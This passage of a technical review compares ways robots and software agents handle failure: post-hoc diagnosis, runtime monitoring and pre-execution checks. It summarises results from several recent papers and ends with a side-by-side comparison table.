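Some failures have no warning signs when the robot makes its plan. Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics*, argue that a sound plan for picking something up can still fail if a person moves the object after the system has checked the plan. Their system therefore checks the plan before the task starts and keeps monitoring the robot as it works.

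The plan lists conditions that must hold before and after each skill. GPT-4o first reviews the whole plan and can add missing conditions. During the task, it checks the conditions before and after every skill, and a planner adds steps to restore any that do not hold. For example, if a black block fills the hole meant for a peg, the review adds the condition that the hole must be empty, and the planner adds a step to remove the block.

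The researchers tested the two parts on 16 failure cases with a real robot, repeating each case ten times.

| Version | Failures detected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan check only | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| Monitoring during the task only | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The plan check caught the equivalent of five of the 16 cases, and the robot then completed all five. Monitoring alone already had a 100% success rate, so adding the plan check could not raise it. Ahmad and colleagues say the check saved time, movements and queries to GPT-4o, but they do not give figures.

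The "reactive" monitoring also includes checks made before an action. In one example, a person puts a red object in the gripper after the plan check. The monitor detects this before the robot tries to grasp a blue one, which prevents a failed grasp. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking repeatedly than for waiting until something fails. A check immediately before a grasp can detect that the object has moved, but not that someone will move it while the gripper is closing.

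In tests that removed one part of the system at a time, success fell from 100% to 98% with one camera image instead of two, to 95% with no images, and to 91.25% without the scene graph. Removing the history of earlier actions made little difference. The system raised no false alarms in 30 runs without failures, but with so few runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

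*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) illustrates the limits of foresight with a robot carrying a lobster in a pan. The robot can level the pan if it starts to tilt, before the lobster slides out, but if the heat makes the lobster jump suddenly, the robot can only respond afterwards. The system handles both cases by measuring the pan's angle and its distance from the lobster.

### Using both timings together

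Diagnosing one action after it is executed can also improve the check before the next. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes several actions, an evaluator scores each, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. A second evaluator then explains what happened and, at milestones such as leaving a room, reassesses earlier actions based on their consequences. The system uses these assessments to train both the first evaluator and the model that proposes actions during the same episode.

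The researchers removed each part in turn. The cupboard test measures how many objects the robot fits into a cupboard.

| Reflection | Household tasks completed | Objects fitted into the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 44.5% |
| After acting only | 11.5% | 53.5% |
| Before acting only | 12.5% | 45.2% |
| Both | 33.7% | 60.2% |

On the household tasks, either part alone made almost no difference on average, but together they tripled the success rate. Hong and colleagues explain that the first evaluator is overconfident until it learns from real outcomes, and that learning from outcomes is wasteful when the robot chooses its actions badly. In the cupboard test, reflection after acting helped much more than reflection before acting. The system tested retrains itself as it works, so an ordinary post-hoc diagnoser might not help as much.

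A comparison of software agents appears to favour intervening before failure. In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model criticises an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The model uses a list of common planning mistakes, compiled by comparing failed and successful runs on other tasks. If the plan stops working, the agent writes a new one and the model reviews that too.

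On 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and tool use, an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed 46.1% without help, 49.7% with Reflexion's notes on its failures, and 58.2% with PreFlect. PreFlect's success rate fell to 50.3% without the list of past mistakes and to 51.5% without replanning during the task, only one and three more tasks, respectively, than with Reflexion. Most of PreFlect's advantage therefore depends on combining early criticism with lessons from past failures and replanning in response to new ones.

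### Corrections for later attempts

Timing also matters when people correct a robot to improve its later attempts. If they intervene only after a mistake, their corrections include the movements needed to recover from it. A policy trained on many such corrections may make those movements when nothing has gone wrong.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, give the operator a headset that displays the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the real workspace. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes control before the robot follows it. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the operator's movement, A⁺, to the rejected one, A⁻, by minimising

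L = −log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

Here ℓ is the policy's ordinary training error for a movement, σ again maps a number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss is small when the policy fits the operator's movement much better than it fits its own rejected plan.

With five correction episodes per condition, one policy averaged 70.3% success on real tasks, compared with 44.0% under HG-DAgger, an established method in which people intervene when they see the robot going wrong. A second policy averaged 76.9%, compared with 57.8% under HG-DAgger. These gains can't be attributed to timing alone, because the two methods also train the policy differently. In a separate comparison, policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on late ones. This supports correcting early, although a robot still needs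 some examples of recovery for failures that nobody foresees.

### The three approaches side by side

Most of the delays in the table come from systems described earlier, such as *SAFE* and Pappa and colleagues' DILLO. The upper end of the range for runtime monitors comes from *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can spot dangerous actions by household robots and reports delays of about 3 to 6 seconds.

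| | Post-hoc diagnosis | Runtime monitor | Pre-execution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | The record of the failure and the events before it | Observations, the policy's internal activity and its actions so far | The proposed action, with a prediction, a rule or earlier successful runs |
| Can it avert this failure? | No | Yes, if the alarm leaves time to act before the latest intervention time (t_stop) and the robot has a useful response | Yes, if the failure is foreseeable and the system can stop or choose a better action |
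| Can it save the task in this attempt? | Yes, if time remains and the robot can repair the damage | Yes, often with more time left than after a full diagnosis | Yes, by keeping the failure from happening, but it needs a fallback for surprises |
| Can it prevent repeats in later attempts? | Yes, if someone or something acts on the diagnosis | Only by catching each repeat in time, unless the alarms lead to a change in the system | Yes, for the errors it covers, as long as it stays in place |
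| Typical delay | Seconds to a minute after the failure | Under a millisecond to several seconds after the warning signs appear | Milliseconds to a few seconds before the action |
| Main error | Naming the wrong cause or step | False alarms, and correct alarms that come too late | Passing bad actions and blocking good ones |
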